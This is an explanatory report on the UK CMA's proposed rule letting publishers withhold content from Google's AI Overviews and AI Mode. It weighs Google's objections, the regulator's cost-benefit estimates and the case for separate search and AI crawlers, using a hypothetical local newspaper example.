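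In the Eastmere example, an overview could still give the bridge's reopening date without using the *Courier*. People in Agarwal and Sen's hidden group saw no overview at all, so the 38% is not an estimate of what the *Courier* would win back. Agarwal and Sen similarly warn that an opt-out alone may not solve the problem, because the presence of the answer keeps people from clicking.

If links inside AI Overviews bring about 8% of clicks, most sites would probably lose little by opting out, though a site like Reddit could lose much more. The possible gain depends mainly on whether Google can find the same information elsewhere, which none of these studies tested.

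The CMA calculated how little traffic publishers would need to protect for the benefits to be worthwhile, but didn't predict how much they would recover. It put UK web publishers' digital revenue at between £3.5 billion and £9 billion a year, so protecting 0.2% of it would be worth £6 million to £17 million a year after discounting. If revenue is proportional to traffic, and 28% of traffic comes from Google Search, publishers would need to protect about 0.7% of their Google Search visits. That is a small share, but the calculation assumes that opting out, or the threat of it, protects some traffic.

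Publishers may eventually be able to test this themselves, because the UK rule requires Google to give them figures on how people engage with their content in AI features. The CMA also plans to use data on impressions (how often a link appears), clicks and referrals to judge whether the rule is helping publishers keep their traffic.

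## What did the UK regulator propose, and with what powers?

The CMA proposed that Google let publishers withhold their pages from AI answers without losing anything in the ordinary search results, explain how it uses their work, and credit them properly. The CMA didn't have to show that Google had broken the law, because the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it write rules for a firm that is very powerful and that many others depend on. In the American case, by contrast, Judge Mehta had rejected an opt-out because it had nothing to do with Google's unlawful acts.

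### How the 2024 Act works

The CMA first has to designate a firm as having strategic market status. Only firms with a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide can qualify, according to the CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026), the paper that introduced the consultation. The CMA must investigate the firm and consult the public. It can then designate the firm if it finds that the firm has entrenched market power and strategic significance in a particular digital activity. The status applies only to that activity.

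Designation does not imply wrongdoing, and it puts no automatic limits on what the firm does. The CMA may decide to impose no rules at all, although it has to keep the question under review. If it does want a rule, known as a conduct requirement, the rule must serve at least one of three objectives:

- fair dealing, which means that the firm treats users fairly and deals with them on reasonable terms;
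- open choices, which means that users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other companies;
- trust and transparency, which means that users have the information they need to understand a service and decide whether and how to use it.

"Users" here includes publishers that rely on Google Search to list their articles, such as the *Eastmere Courier*, even if nobody in their newsrooms uses it to search. The CMA based the Publisher CR, its proposed rule on publishers' content, on fair dealing and on trust and transparency.

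The rule must also belong to a type on a closed list in section 20 of the Act. Some types require a firm to do something, such as trade on fair and reasonable terms, and others forbid something, such as using data unfairly. For the opt-out, the CMA relied on its power to stop a firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its products alongside another. It reasoned that a newspaper that wanted a search listing also had, in practice, to supply content to Google's AI features. The government's explanatory notes to the Act extend this power to two parts of the same designated activity, which matters because AI Overviews are part of Google Search.

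Finally, the rule must be proportionate, which the CMA judges by four tests. The rule must be effective, no more onerous than its aim requires, and the least onerous of any equally effective options, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its aim. Before imposing a rule, the CMA must consider the likely benefits to consumers and hold a public consultation. It can change or withdraw the rule later.

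### Why the CMA designated Google

The CMA opened its investigation into Google's search business on 14 January 2025. It was the first under the Act, and it ended with the designation on 10 October.

The main reason was Google's share of the market. Among traditional search engines, Google had handled over 90% of UK searches for at least 15 years, and the CMA expected it to remain strong for at least another five years. Google owns the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, which give it influence over how people reach a search engine, and it pays Apple large sums to be the default on Apple's devices. Even where people can choose their default search engine, they overwhelmingly end up with Google.

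Google had strategic significance because so many businesses reach their customers through it. More than 200,000 UK firms spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in a year. The CMA also found that changing the layout of the results page could affect businesses across many sectors.

The 90% figure compares Google only with other traditional search engines, so it excludes ChatGPT and similar assistants. The CMA considered some of these assistants an emerging threat to Google, but thought it too uncertain whether they would become a lasting one. That judgement was reasonable for 2025, but it is the part of the case most likely to become outdated. Even if it does, the argument about publishers would be little weaker, because they depend on the visits Google sends them now.

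The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant or Vertex AI, which the CMA treated as separate from search. The Publisher CR could still affect those products, because it regulates what Google does with pages it collects for search.

### From the roadmap to the consultation

On 24 June 2025, when the CMA proposed the designation, it also published a "roadmap" of measures it might take, to give Google and other businesses some warning. The four early priorities became the proposals of 28 January 2026. The CMA put off a fifth idea, ensuring that publishers receive fair and reasonable terms for their content. It planned to watch the effect of its first measures for 12 months before deciding whether to go further, according to its blog post *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026).

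The consultation closed at 5pm on 25 February, four weeks after it opened. During February the CMA held an online roundtable on each proposal, according to its case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*. The choice screens roundtable on 9 February drew 30 businesses, two trade associations, a consumer organisation and an academic institution, according to the CMA's *Search SMS* (2026). SCiDA, a research project on digital competition, attended three roundtables, including the one on publishers. It reported a common worry that Google might interpret vague requirements in ways that limited their effect on competition.

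Two of the three companion proposals became binding on 17 June 2026. The fair ranking rule requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, give notice of significant changes, and let publishers raise concerns. It also covers ranking inside AI answers. According to the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google may not take into account whether a publisher has exercised a legal right, which gives sites that opt out some extra protection. The CMA gave Google six months to comply, so this rule takes effect in mid-December.

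The data portability rule, which had a three-month deadline, requires Google to provide free tools for transferring people's search data to other companies if those people agree (CMA, *Google search data portability conduct requirement*, 2026). Google can comply by offering in the UK the tool it built to meet EU law (CMA, *Data portability CR decision document*).

The choice screen proposal has taken longer. It would require Google to ask people on Android phones and in Chrome which search engine they want to use. The CMA opened a second consultation on an updated version on 23 September. It published the responses on 26 October and was then still analysing them, according to the consultation page, also titled *Google’s general search services* (2026).

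### What the draft Publisher CR required

The CMA wanted to solve three problems. The first was that publishers lacked choice over how Google used the pages it crawled for search. This also affected competition, because rival AI companies had no search listing to offer in return for content. Data from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, suggested that publishers opted out of Google-Extended much less often than they blocked rival AI assistants.

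Google also didn't tell publishers how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews, and its terms of service prohibit scraping (automatically copying) its results pages to find out.

The remaining problem was attribution, or how accurately and prominently Google credits its sources. Readers need attribution to check an answer, and a publisher's reputation can suffer if an overview misreports its story. The CMA acknowledged that Google had been improving its attribution, but thought Google had too little incentive to continue while publishers had no practical way to opt out.

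Under the draft, Google would have to:

- give publishers effective controls to withhold their content from grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features, and from both training and grounding in its AI services outside Search;
- keep those controls up to date as its AI products change;
- avoid deliberately lowering the ranking of opted-out pages, or displaying them differently in ordinary results;
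- avoid getting round an opt-out by obtaining the same content elsewhere;
- explain how it uses publishers' content and what each control covers;
- give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features;
- take reasonable steps to attribute content sufficiently, and publish an account of how it does this and how it measures the accuracy of its answers.

The draft protected anyone who makes content available to people in the UK through Google Search, so a recipe blogger in Canada could qualify.

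These duties are broad, and the CMA put most of the practical detail in a set of interpretative notes. Google could depart from the notes if it could show that it still complied with the rule. The notes called for an opt-out that worked for a single page or a whole section of a site. With that, the editor of the *Courier* could have withheld the bridge story from AI answers while keeping the extract under its ordinary link. No combination of Google's existing settings allowed this.

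The notes also defined the scope of the controls by function, so that Google could not define it with a list of products. The controls would cover any service that uses publishers' content to produce a substantial amount of AI-generated output in response to people's queries. This would include future features that worked in the same way, whatever their names.

The protection had limits. Google could not pay another company to crawl the *Courier*, but it could use an open dataset containing a legally obtained copy of the article. The ban on lowering a page's ranking covered only deliberate action, because the CMA accepted that an opt-out might have indirect effects Google couldn't control.

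The CMA expected Google to report engagement with AI features, including impressions, clicks and click-through rates, separately from the rest of Search. It also wanted publishers to be able to judge the quality of those clicks, perhaps by having Google mark visits that came from an AI feature. Publishers could then have tested Liz Reid's claim that overviews bring them better visitors.

Google would have had six months to comply once the CMA imposed the rule. The CMA proposed an independent audit at the start, including attempts to make opted-out content appear in AI answers. It considered the extra cost worthwhile because publishers didn't trust Google to run its controls as described. Google would then report every six months on matters such as how many publishers used the controls and whether it had signed contracts that affected their choice.

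### What the draft left out

The most important omission was fine-tuning within Search. Even if the *Courier* had used every control in the draft, Google could still have used the bridge article to teach a model how to summarise local news.

Several publishers had raised concerns with the CMA about this use. Google replied that the practice did them no realistic harm, and that an opt-out could backfire because Google uses fine-tuned models to understand queries and rank pages as well as to write answers. The CMA provisionally decided that control over grounding was enough within Search, since AI answers stay close to the pages Google retrieves for them.

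Excluding fine-tuning in Search makes sense if the purpose is to protect publishers' traffic, because the retrieved text is what can replace a visit. But the CMA had set itself the wider aim of giving publishers a meaningful choice over how Google's AI uses content collected for search, and fine-tuning is one of those uses. The draft also let publishers refuse training for Gemini outside Search, where Google has less market power, but not fine-tuning inside it. By June the CMA had changed its position.

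The draft did not require Google to pay for content either. The CMA described the opt-out as an important precondition for fairer negotiations, reasoning that a publisher can bargain only if it can refuse. One publisher called the ability to withhold consent its main leverage. That leverage may be weak for a site whose information Google can easily find elsewhere, and stronger for one with original reporting or data.

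The CMA also decided against separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Several publishers had asked for them, and one said they would help it understand what readers wanted from each feature. Google objected that individual features change over time and that it had never broken down its search data in this way. The CMA wasn't convinced that publishers could use the extra detail, but it asked for more evidence. The publishers had a good case. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggested that the two features may affect traffic quite differently, and a combined figure could hide the difference.

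The CMA also did not propose a formal complaints process for publishers whose work Google had misreported. Google already receives hundreds of thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a day on its AI answers. The CMA thought individual complaints would be expensive to handle and difficult to resolve, since the same query can produce a different answer each time. A publisher could instead withdraw the page, and perhaps tell Google why. This would be quicker than a complaint, but the publisher would lose its link in the answer.

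Outside Search, the draft left Google-Extended as a single setting for both training and grounding, with no easy way to apply it to one page. The CMA asked for evidence on splitting the setting and making page-level control easier. It also considered making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, but rejected this as more costly than better controls.

### The CMA's estimate of costs and benefits

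The last of the four proportionality tests requires the CMA to weigh a rule's disadvantages against its aim. The CMA doesn't usually try to quantify these effects precisely, but here it published an illustrative calculation.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to UK publishers, per year | £6 million | £17 million |
| Benefit to UK consumers, per year | £26 million | £94 million |
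| Total benefit, per year | £32 million | £111 million |
| Direct cost to Google, per year | no figure | up to £40 million |

To estimate the benefit to publishers, the CMA assumed that the rule would protect 0.2% of their digital revenue. For its lower revenue figure, £3.5 billion a year, it started with the roughly £2.6 billion that advertisers spend on open display advertising, which appears across many independent websites. Publishers receive about 65% of this, or £1.7 billion, and the CMA doubled that amount to allow for subscriptions and other income. For the higher figure, £9 billion, it doubled the £592 million that UK news publishers earned from digital advertising in 2023, then scaled up the result to cover all web publishers, on the basis that news makes up about 13% of the time people spend online away from the large platforms.

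The CMA based the consumers' benefit on consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. In a 2014 working paper, Smaranda Pantea and Bertin Martens estimated the surplus from online content in the UK at between £33 billion and £121 billion a year. The CMA took 29% of this, the share of online time that people spend outside the 12 largest platforms, and adjusted it for inflation. It then assumed the rule would keep 0.2% of that content viable. Both benefits start in the second year, and the CMA discounted their future value by 3.5% a year.

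The CMA meant its £40 million cost estimate as an upper limit and expected the true cost to be well below it, partly because Google already ran detailed controls such as nosnippet. Most of the estimate is for designing and building the new control. Google had said only that the control would cost less than separate crawlers, which it put at over £150 million a year. The transparency and attribution duties accounted for no more than £3.5 million a year.

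If the cost reached £40 million, it would exceed the low estimate of the benefits. The comparison also makes the rule look slightly better than it should, because the CMA averaged the costs over five years but the benefits over only the four years in which they occur. Averaged over five years, the benefits are about £26 million to £89 million. The CMA noted that its cost limit was still below the middle of this range.

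The more serious weakness is that the 0.2% is assumed rather than forecast. On the same figures, a rule costing £40 million a year would pay for itself if it protected between about 0.1% and 0.3% of publishers' revenue and of the content people value. That is a small share, and a cheaper control would need to protect even less, but the calculation can't show that the rule would protect that much.

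The estimated benefits may be too high or too low. Some of the publishers' extra revenue might just be a transfer from Google, which wouldn't make the country better off. The consumer estimate treats 0.2% of content as depending on the rule, although a small loss of income might not cause a website to publish less. It also still includes some large platforms, although the CMA expected the rule to help mainly smaller and UK-specific publishers. But the consumer estimate doesn't account for growth since 2011 in the UK's population and in the time people spend online. The CMA also left out several benefits that it couldn't easily measure, including a better-informed public, new licensing deals and stronger competition from other AI assistants.

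The CMA compared the rule with a future in which Google kept its existing controls. Google's announcement on the same day made that future less likely. If Google was going to build an opt-out anyway, the rule would account for less of both the cost and the benefit. The CMA answered that publishers wouldn't trust a voluntary control without outside checks on whether it worked.

The £40 million also excludes any cost to people who use Google. The CMA thought AI answers were unlikely to get much worse, because Google could usually find a substitute for a missing page and could pay important publishers to stay. But it acknowledged that if opt-outs made some overviews worse, even a few extra seconds of searching each time could cost UK users millions of pounds a year.

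## Would letting sites opt out break Google Search?

A basic opt-out from AI answers would probably not break Google Search, and Google largely accepted this within a month of its warning. Google said in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (25 February 2026) that it had reviewed the plan for a control over grounding and considered it "achievable". The CMA had recorded in January that Google, given the chance, had not identified any particular harm to users from a control limited to grounding and display.

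Google's remaining objections were mostly to things that the CMA or publishers wanted on top of the basic opt-out.

| Google's claim | What Google was arguing against | Who Google said would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Search is one integrated product | Separate traffic figures for each feature | Publishers, because the figures would mislead them |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one experience | Separate traffic figures for each AI feature | Publishers, for the same reason |
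| Page-level controls need constant re-crawling | Opt-outs for single pages | Google, publishers and searchers |
| Withholding pages from fine-tuning could harm ranking | A control over fine-tuning in Search | Publishers and searchers |
| Separate choices on training and grounding invite free-riding | Splitting Google-Extended in two | Google's AI products and the people who use them |

Much of what Google described was a burden on itself or a risk to the publishers asking for the controls, rather than worse results for searchers, which is what most people would take "breaking Search" to mean.

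### One product or several?

Google told the CMA that Search "is an integrated product and not merely a collection of separable features". This is a fair description, because the features share an index and compete for space on the same page. Google has also kept combining them. In July, Southern (2026) reported in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that Google was putting Top Stories carousels, which are rows of recent news articles, inside AI Overviews. A newspaper that opts out of the overviews may lose its chance of appearing in those carousels.

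But AI features and ordinary search can share most of their systems and still use different pages. The nosnippet tag already showed that Google could leave a page out of AI features and still list it in search results. Sites still lacked a way to do this without losing the extract under their link. The CMA expected a new control to work largely within Google's existing systems.

Integration is a better argument that a site would lose something by opting out than that an opt-out would be hard to build. Google gave the CMA the example of a publisher that leaves AI Overviews and so has fewer opportunities to attract clicks, which may affect its traffic. As Google moves more of Search's ordinary features into AI answers, a site gives up more by opting out. That would make the opt-out less attractive, but not harder to build. Google also largely controls how much a site gives up, because it decides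 where each feature goes.

According to the CMA, Google also said its two main AI features were "increasingly functioning as a unified experience rather than distinct silos". Someone in Eastmere might read an overview about the bridge, ask a follow-up question about buses, and then click a link to the *Courier* in AI Mode's reply. Google argued that dividing clicks between the features would misrepresent how people behave and produce figures that would be hard to compare over time.

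The bus example is awkward to count, but Google could credit the click to whichever feature showed the link and explain that rule to publishers. Separate figures would be imperfect, like most web statistics, but the movement between features that Google describes wouldn't make them useless. Frequent changes to the features could well make the figures volatile.

Several publishers also wanted a separate opt-out for each feature. The CMA reported that DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, was among those worried about bundling. With a single opt-out, a newspaper might feel it had to stay in AI Overviews because they are so prominent, and would then have to supply content to AI Mode as well. The CMA agreed that separate opt-outs could be effective, but decided against them because they might be harder on Google and make the choice too complicated for publishers.

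Google's argument largely succeeded here. Publishers also wanted simplicity. DMG Media asked for controls that were "simple, prominent and frictionless to exercise", and each additional switch makes that harder. Google went on to build a single toggle for AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover, according to its explanation quoted in EMARKETER's *Google’s UK-forced AI toggle gives publishers an opt-out without penalty*. If people use the features as one, Google has a sensible reason to offer a single switch, but not to refuse an opt-out altogether.

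### Opting out one page at a time

Google's objection to page-level controls came closest to its January warning. It told the CMA that they could cause "user confusion and a fragmented and inconsistent user experience". Google also expected the controls to raise costs for itself and for publishers, whose servers have to answer each visit from its crawler. It reasoned that publishers would keep opting pages in and out, so it would have to keep crawling those pages to stay up to date.

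Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association, a trade body for UK news publishers, disagreed. They told the CMA that page-level controls were technically feasible and that Google could add a tag like those it already offered. The CMA said it had seen no evidence that such controls would require more crawling. In January it had accepted that page-level controls might cost more than a control based on robots.txt, but it inferred that the cost was manageable because nosnippet already existed.

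The publishers and the CMA have the stronger argument. Googlebot already revisits pages to check for changes, and it reads their tags on the same visit. A new tag would add one more line to read, but not necessarily an extra visit.

Google might need to crawl more if publishers wanted a tag to take effect quickly. The *Courier*'s editor may want to withdraw a story within the hour, but Googlebot may not return for days. Google could avoid this by accepting a list of pages through Search Console, which already has a tool for temporarily hiding a page from Search. The CMA suggested adding a similar function for AI features. The re-crawling claim therefore applies mainly to fast controls that depend on tags.

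The claim about inconsistent results is also weak. Suppose the *Courier* withholds its investigation into the bridge repair contract but lets Google use its traffic news. An overview about the diversion might cite the newspaper, while one about the contract would not. Few readers would notice, because overviews appear for only a minority of searches and the same question can produce different answers. Google stressed that its AI responses are "non-deterministic".

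Page-level controls could leave Google with more material. If the *Courier* could only opt out as a whole, it would have to withdraw its traffic news to protect its investigation. But the CMA expected finer controls to lead more publishers to opt out, including those that could not realistically withdraw everything, so it is hard to predict which design would remove more pages.

Finer controls also help publishers that want to treat pages in the same section differently. A newspaper may keep subscriber-only and free articles together, and a setting for the whole section could not separate them. The CMA gave such premium content as one reason for page-level control. Another was that AI summaries may discourage visits to some pages much more than to others.

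Google's argument about factual errors was stronger. The CMA had suggested that a publisher could withdraw a page if an AI answer misreported it. Google replied that this would not necessarily fix a systematic problem, because the answers vary. Google is right that an overview could repeat the mistake using another site. But withdrawing the page would remove the first publisher's name from beside the error, which may be what that publisher cares about most.

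In later discussions, Google told the CMA that page-level controls were feasible but would take nine months to introduce. The CMA agreed to this timetable, which gives Google until early March 2027. Google still objected to any requirement that the controls be automatable (so that a publisher's software could set them), interoperable (so that they worked with other companies' systems) or fast-acting. It said such requirements would be disproportionate and would not make the controls more effective.

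Google also warned that it would be damaging to build one system if the industry then settled on another. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a group working on how websites should state their preferences about AI. Google's concern about wasted work is reasonable, and the CMA said it would consider changing its requirement if a different standard emerged. But by this stage Google had accepted that Search could accommodate page-level opt-outs, and the disagreement was about timing and design.

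### Could a fine-tuning opt-out lower a site's ranking?

Google's most serious technical objection was to letting sites withhold their articles from fine-tuning. Google argued that the same models help rank pages, so Search might become worse at judging the relevance of any articles the *Courier* withheld. The newspaper could then rank lower in the ordinary results, which an opt-out is meant to prevent, and searchers might see a less useful list of links.

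Google could exclude the articles from the models that write answers while still using them for the models that rank pages. In January the CMA recorded Google's view that this distinction was a "false dichotomy", because a model built for one job can later take on others. Google said a strict boundary would probably require it to develop and maintain duplicate models.

The publishers DMG Media and Guardian Media Group told the CMA that Google's generative and ranking systems were already distinct, and that Google could keep them separate without a major technical burden. The Consumer Choice Centre, an advocacy group, was closer to Google's view, warning that a separate training control could make Google's systems more complex, reduce the quality of its products or slow the improvement of its models.

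Some publishers also saw a loophole. If they could opt out of grounding but not fine-tuning, Google might rely more on what its models had already learned from their pages. This is unlikely to work for breaking news, such as when a bridge will reopen, because a model can't learn it in advance. It is more plausible for recipes, because the way to poach an egg doesn't change much and a model that had learned it might not need to look it up again.

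The risk to a single site's ranking is probably small. The *Courier*'s articles would be a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, and a model could learn to recognise a useful local news story from thousands of other newspapers. Google could also still analyse the *Courier*'s pages to rank them. The risk would be greater if nearly every local newspaper in the UK opted out, because the models might learn less about small towns and council business. This is also uncertain, and outsiders can't check how large Google thought the problem was because the CMA withheld part of its evidence.

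In June, the CMA nevertheless extended the rule to fine-tuning in Search. It concluded that Google could mitigate the risk to ranking and that any loss of quality was unlikely to be significant. As with grounding, it based this on the size of Google's index and Google's ability to pay for content.

Google's later discussions with the CMA also weaken its original argument. Google confirmed that it could respect Google-Extended when fine-tuning the models used exclusively to generate AI responses in Search, so it would not add back pages that a site had withheld through that setting. It did not expect to need an additional control for this. If Google has models that only generate responses, separating generation from ranking is more practical than it had suggested.

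But the word "exclusively" means that what Google described as feasible does not cover a model that both writes answers and ranks pages. Google may combine those jobs more often in future, which would raise the question of ranking again.

The control would also cover only future fine-tuning, because Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove pages from models already trained on them. Publishers, particularly those with large archives, would therefore gain less, but opt-outs wouldn't make existing models worse.

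### Is it free-riding to refuse training?

The dispute over free-riding was about Google's AI products outside Search. Many publishers wanted to split Google-Extended into separate settings for training and grounding. Google called this "a free-rider's charter", saying publishers would accept the grounding that can bring them visitors but refuse the training that makes the products possible.

Opting out of training creates a collective problem. If one newspaper refused to let its articles be used to train Gemini, the model would hardly change, so the newspaper could keep its links while relying on other sites to supply the data. If most sites did the same, the model might become noticeably worse, fewer people might use it, and the links would be worth less to everyone.

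Even so, "free-rider" is an odd description of a publisher that allows grounding, since it supplies current information for Google's answers in return for links. Training is a different use of its work and doesn't usually bring visitors to its website. If Google needs a newspaper's archive for training, it can offer to pay for it. Publishers told the CMA that separate choices would help them bargain for payment, because they could negotiate over each use.

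Google already allows much the same combination in Search, where sites that use Google-Extended can still appear in AI Overviews. Google later went further in what it accepted about fine-tuning. It would be hard for Google to argue that a combination it permits in its main product would be ruinous in the Gemini app.

Google had more success with a simpler argument against splitting Google-Extended into separate settings. The CMA's stated concern was that publishers didn't understand what Google-Extended covered. Google replied that a clearer explanation would solve this, and that a split would require it to rework the setting worldwide and give publishers more to manage. The CMA did not require the split. It didn't endorse the free-riding argument, but said it had seen no evidence that separate settings were necessary to address its concerns.

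### The "huge engineering project"

Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, told publishers that letting them leave AI Overviews without affecting their place in search was a "huge engineering project", according to *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026). She was speaking in London on 11 February 2026, at a conference held by FT Strategies, the *Financial Times*'s consulting business, PPC Land reported. The reason she gave was that "AI is integral to how search works", according to Search Engine Roundtable, which was quoting Tobitt's publication, Press Gazette.

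Connal was describing the amount of work involved, not harm to searchers. Google had similarly told the CMA that a new control would involve "massive complexity" because it had to connect directly with the systems for crawling, indexing and serving results. Engineers working on it would also have less time for other projects.

This is believable. Google is used to removing pages from Search altogether, but PPC Land (2026) explained that the difficulty was blocking a page from AI Overviews and AI Mode while still indexing and ranking it normally. Google also has to do this reliably for a vast number of pages, including ones that change while the control is in force.

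A huge project can still be feasible. Two weeks after Connal spoke, Google called the control achievable, and on 18 March Google (2026) said it was "developing" the control. On 3 June, sixteen weeks after the conference, Google began testing a toggle in Search Console.

That sixteen-week interval makes it hard to treat Connal's remark as a reason why publishers could not have an opt-out, although it doesn't show how much work was involved. Google had been evaluating more detailed controls since at least April 2024, as the CMA noted from the slides in the US case, and the toggle it began testing in June applied to whole sites, with page-level controls still to come.

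The CMA took Google's decision to develop the control as a sign that the cost was unlikely to be high. That inference is rather weak, because Google knew a binding rule was likely and might have built even an expensive control to prepare for it. The existence of similar controls, such as nosnippet, is better evidence that the cost was unlikely to be high.

Google would bear the cost of letting sites opt out, whatever it is. Searchers might notice it indirectly if engineers postponed improvements people wanted, but that effect would be hard to estimate without knowing what the engineers would otherwise have done.

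### What searchers could lose

The more direct risk to searchers is that AI answers get worse because good sources have opted out. Suppose the *Courier* has opted out of AI Overviews when the council postpones the reopening of the Eastmere bridge. The newspaper reports the new date at once, but the council doesn't update its website. An overview based on the council's page gives the old date, while the *Courier*'s extract further down gives the new one. The results would be fragmented and confusing, even though every part of Google's system had worked as intended.

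The CMA thought Google could often replace a missing page. When Google began testing its opt-out control, The Decoder argued that publishers opting out would not slow down or weaken the company. These arguments are convincing for questions that hundreds of sites can answer, but less so for local news, original investigations and specialist data, where there may be only one or two good sources.

Google can reduce the harm by not showing an overview. It told the CMA that overviews appear only where Search has "high confidence" in their quality. If that check works well, losing an important source should sometimes make the overview disappear, leaving the searcher to read the links. This would take longer, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. The bridge example is worse because Google's systems might have high confidence in an out-of-date official page.

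Google can also pay publishers to stay, which weakens its warning as an argument against opt-outs. It has a strong reason to pay any site whose absence would make AI answers much worse, and searchers lose little when a site that is easy to replace leaves. Google seemed to recognise that some departures would matter, telling the CMA that publishers opting out over poor attribution would affect its "ability to show AI Overviews and AI Mode".

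Google could measure the harm directly by withholding a random selection of sites from grounding, asking reviewers to check the resulting answers, and repeating the test with larger selections. It would also need to test groups of sites that are likely to leave together, such as newspapers, since the losses might be concentrated in a few subjects. Google has already run a randomised trial of how overviews affect clicks, so it should be able to run this experiment too. The part of its consultation response on publishers gives no such results.

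## Should Google have to use separate crawlers for search and AI?

The CMA decided not to make Google use separate crawlers because it expected an opt-out setting to work about as well and cost less. It was probably right about the cost. The publishers' better argument was that a setting requires them to trust Google, which still collects their pages and promises not to use them in AI answers. If Google used a separate AI crawler, they could block it themselves.

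One version the CMA considered would replace Googlebot with three crawlers: one for the search index, one for training and fine-tuning, and one for grounding. A site could block any of them. SCiDA reported that several participants at the February roundtable on publishers wanted separate crawlers for search and AI.

### One article under each system

Suppose the *Eastmere Courier* publishes an investigation into the bridge repair contract at 9am. It wants the story in ordinary search results but not in AI answers. The newspaper's server keeps a log of every request for a page. With a single Googlebot and an opt-out setting, the log might contain this line:

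```
09:12  Googlebot         /news/bridge-contract  200
```

The status code 200 means the server sent the page, so Google now has the article. When somebody searches for the contract, Google's systems should apply the opt-out and keep the article from the model that writes the AI Overview. The log would look the same if they failed to do this.

With one crawler for search and another for AI (the names are invented), the log might look like this:

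```
09:12  Googlebot-search  /news/bridge-contract  200
09:20  Googlebot-AI      /news/bridge-contract  403
```

Each request from a crawler includes a name, called its user agent. The *Courier*'s firewall, which filters incoming requests, blocks any that carry the AI crawler's name. The server records the blocked request as a 403, so the editor can see that the crawler requested the article and didn't receive it.

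The firewall matters because a site can only state a preference in robots.txt, and a badly behaved crawler can ignore it. Many sites already use firewalls against other AI companies, according to *Google's AI advantage*, a post by Palmieri and Hufnagel on Cloudflare's blog. Between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites used Cloudflare's tool to block crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot as to block Googlebot and Microsoft's search crawler, Bingbot.

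### What publishers hoped to gain

Publishers wanted these logs partly to help them bargain. DMG Media's *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services* says that if Google uses a single crawler, a publisher can't see when or how often its pages are taken for grounding, fine-tuning or training. Google could supply these figures, but DMG Media thought it inappropriate for publishers to depend on Google for them while negotiating the price it would pay.

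The News/Media Alliance, a US-based trade body for more than 2,200 publishers, also wanted controls that could change with an article's age. A newspaper could block the AI crawler while a story was new and bringing in readers, then allow it later.

Separate crawlers would also work with tools that publishers already use to charge AI companies. Under Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" system, a site can admit a crawler, block it or demand payment for access. A site can't demand payment from Googlebot without risking its search listing.

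Cloudflare (2026) told the CMA that this gives Google an unfair advantage over AI companies that have to negotiate. In December 2025 and January 2026, Googlebot crawled about 1.8 times as many different pages as GPTBot, and 167 times as many as the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company. Part of the gap is probably because a general search engine needs to crawl more pages. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in separate crawlers, since it sells tools for blocking and charging them.

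However, a count of visits is a poor measure of how much Google uses an article. Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* warns that an AI system can store content and reuse it in many answers. The *Courier* might earn a fee for one visit at 9.20 while Google used its investigation in thousands of overviews. To set a sensible price, the *Courier* would still need figures from Google on how often it used the article.

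A market for content does not seem to require separate crawlers either. According to DMG Media, Microsoft lets publishers control whether its grounding tool uses their content, and has built a marketplace for licensed content based on that control. Yet Microsoft's crawler, Bingbot, combines search and AI crawling, as Googlebot does, according to Palmieri and Hufnagel.

If they are right about Bingbot, Microsoft is also a poor example of a company that already separates its crawlers. The CMA noted in its final decision that the Association of Online Publishers cited both Microsoft and OpenAI to show that separation was feasible. OpenAI is a better example, since it and Anthropic each run different crawlers for different purposes, according to Cloudflare.

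Cloudflare also argued that separate crawlers would be simpler for publishers, because Google would have to declare why it was crawling and publishers would not have to work out what its controls do. This is true for a newspaper with staff and software to manage crawlers, but less so for a blogger who publishes on someone else's platform. Many people who publish this way can't change their robots.txt file or server settings, according to Cooper and Arnao (2026) in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google’s General Search Services*, a submission from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects research with technology policy. They were criticising the controls that the CMA seemed to have in mind, but such bloggers would have the same difficulty with a separate crawler.

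### The cost of fetching pages twice

According to the CMA, Google called crawler separation an extreme structural remedy that would cause major disruption to Search and its users. Microsoft said it would be disproportionate. *Submission on Google's general search services* (2026), by the tech industry association Chamber of Progress, made the same objection.

Much of the cost would come from fetching and storing the same pages twice. The CMA published these estimates in January but withheld Google's exact figures:

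| Cost of separate crawlers | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's direct costs | Over £150 million a year | Google |
| Retraining AI models | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Google |
| AI work that Google would have to postpone | Billions of pounds a year | Google |
| Costs to websites, web hosts and delivery networks | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Google |
| Data transfer for websites and their hosts | At least £25 million to £50 million a year | CMA |
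| Electricity for Google's extra crawling | £30 million to £45 million a year | CMA |

Google's direct costs include building a separate index, moving data into it and controlling which products can read it. Google warned that its estimates were only "directional". The CMA gave weight to the rough size of the direct costs but said it didn't need to examine the indirect costs in detail, so its decision didn't depend on the withheld estimate, which was in the billions.

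To estimate the cost of data transfer, the CMA used OpenAI's crawlers as a guide to how active a separate AI crawler might be. In July 2025, they operated at about 30% of Googlebot's scale. The CMA then assumed that the new crawler would fetch 30% of Google's 100-million-gigabyte index each month, at 12 US cents per gigabyte. This comes to about $43 million a year, or £25 million after converting to pounds, discounting, and assuming no costs in the first year. For the £50 million figure, the CMA assumed twice as much data.

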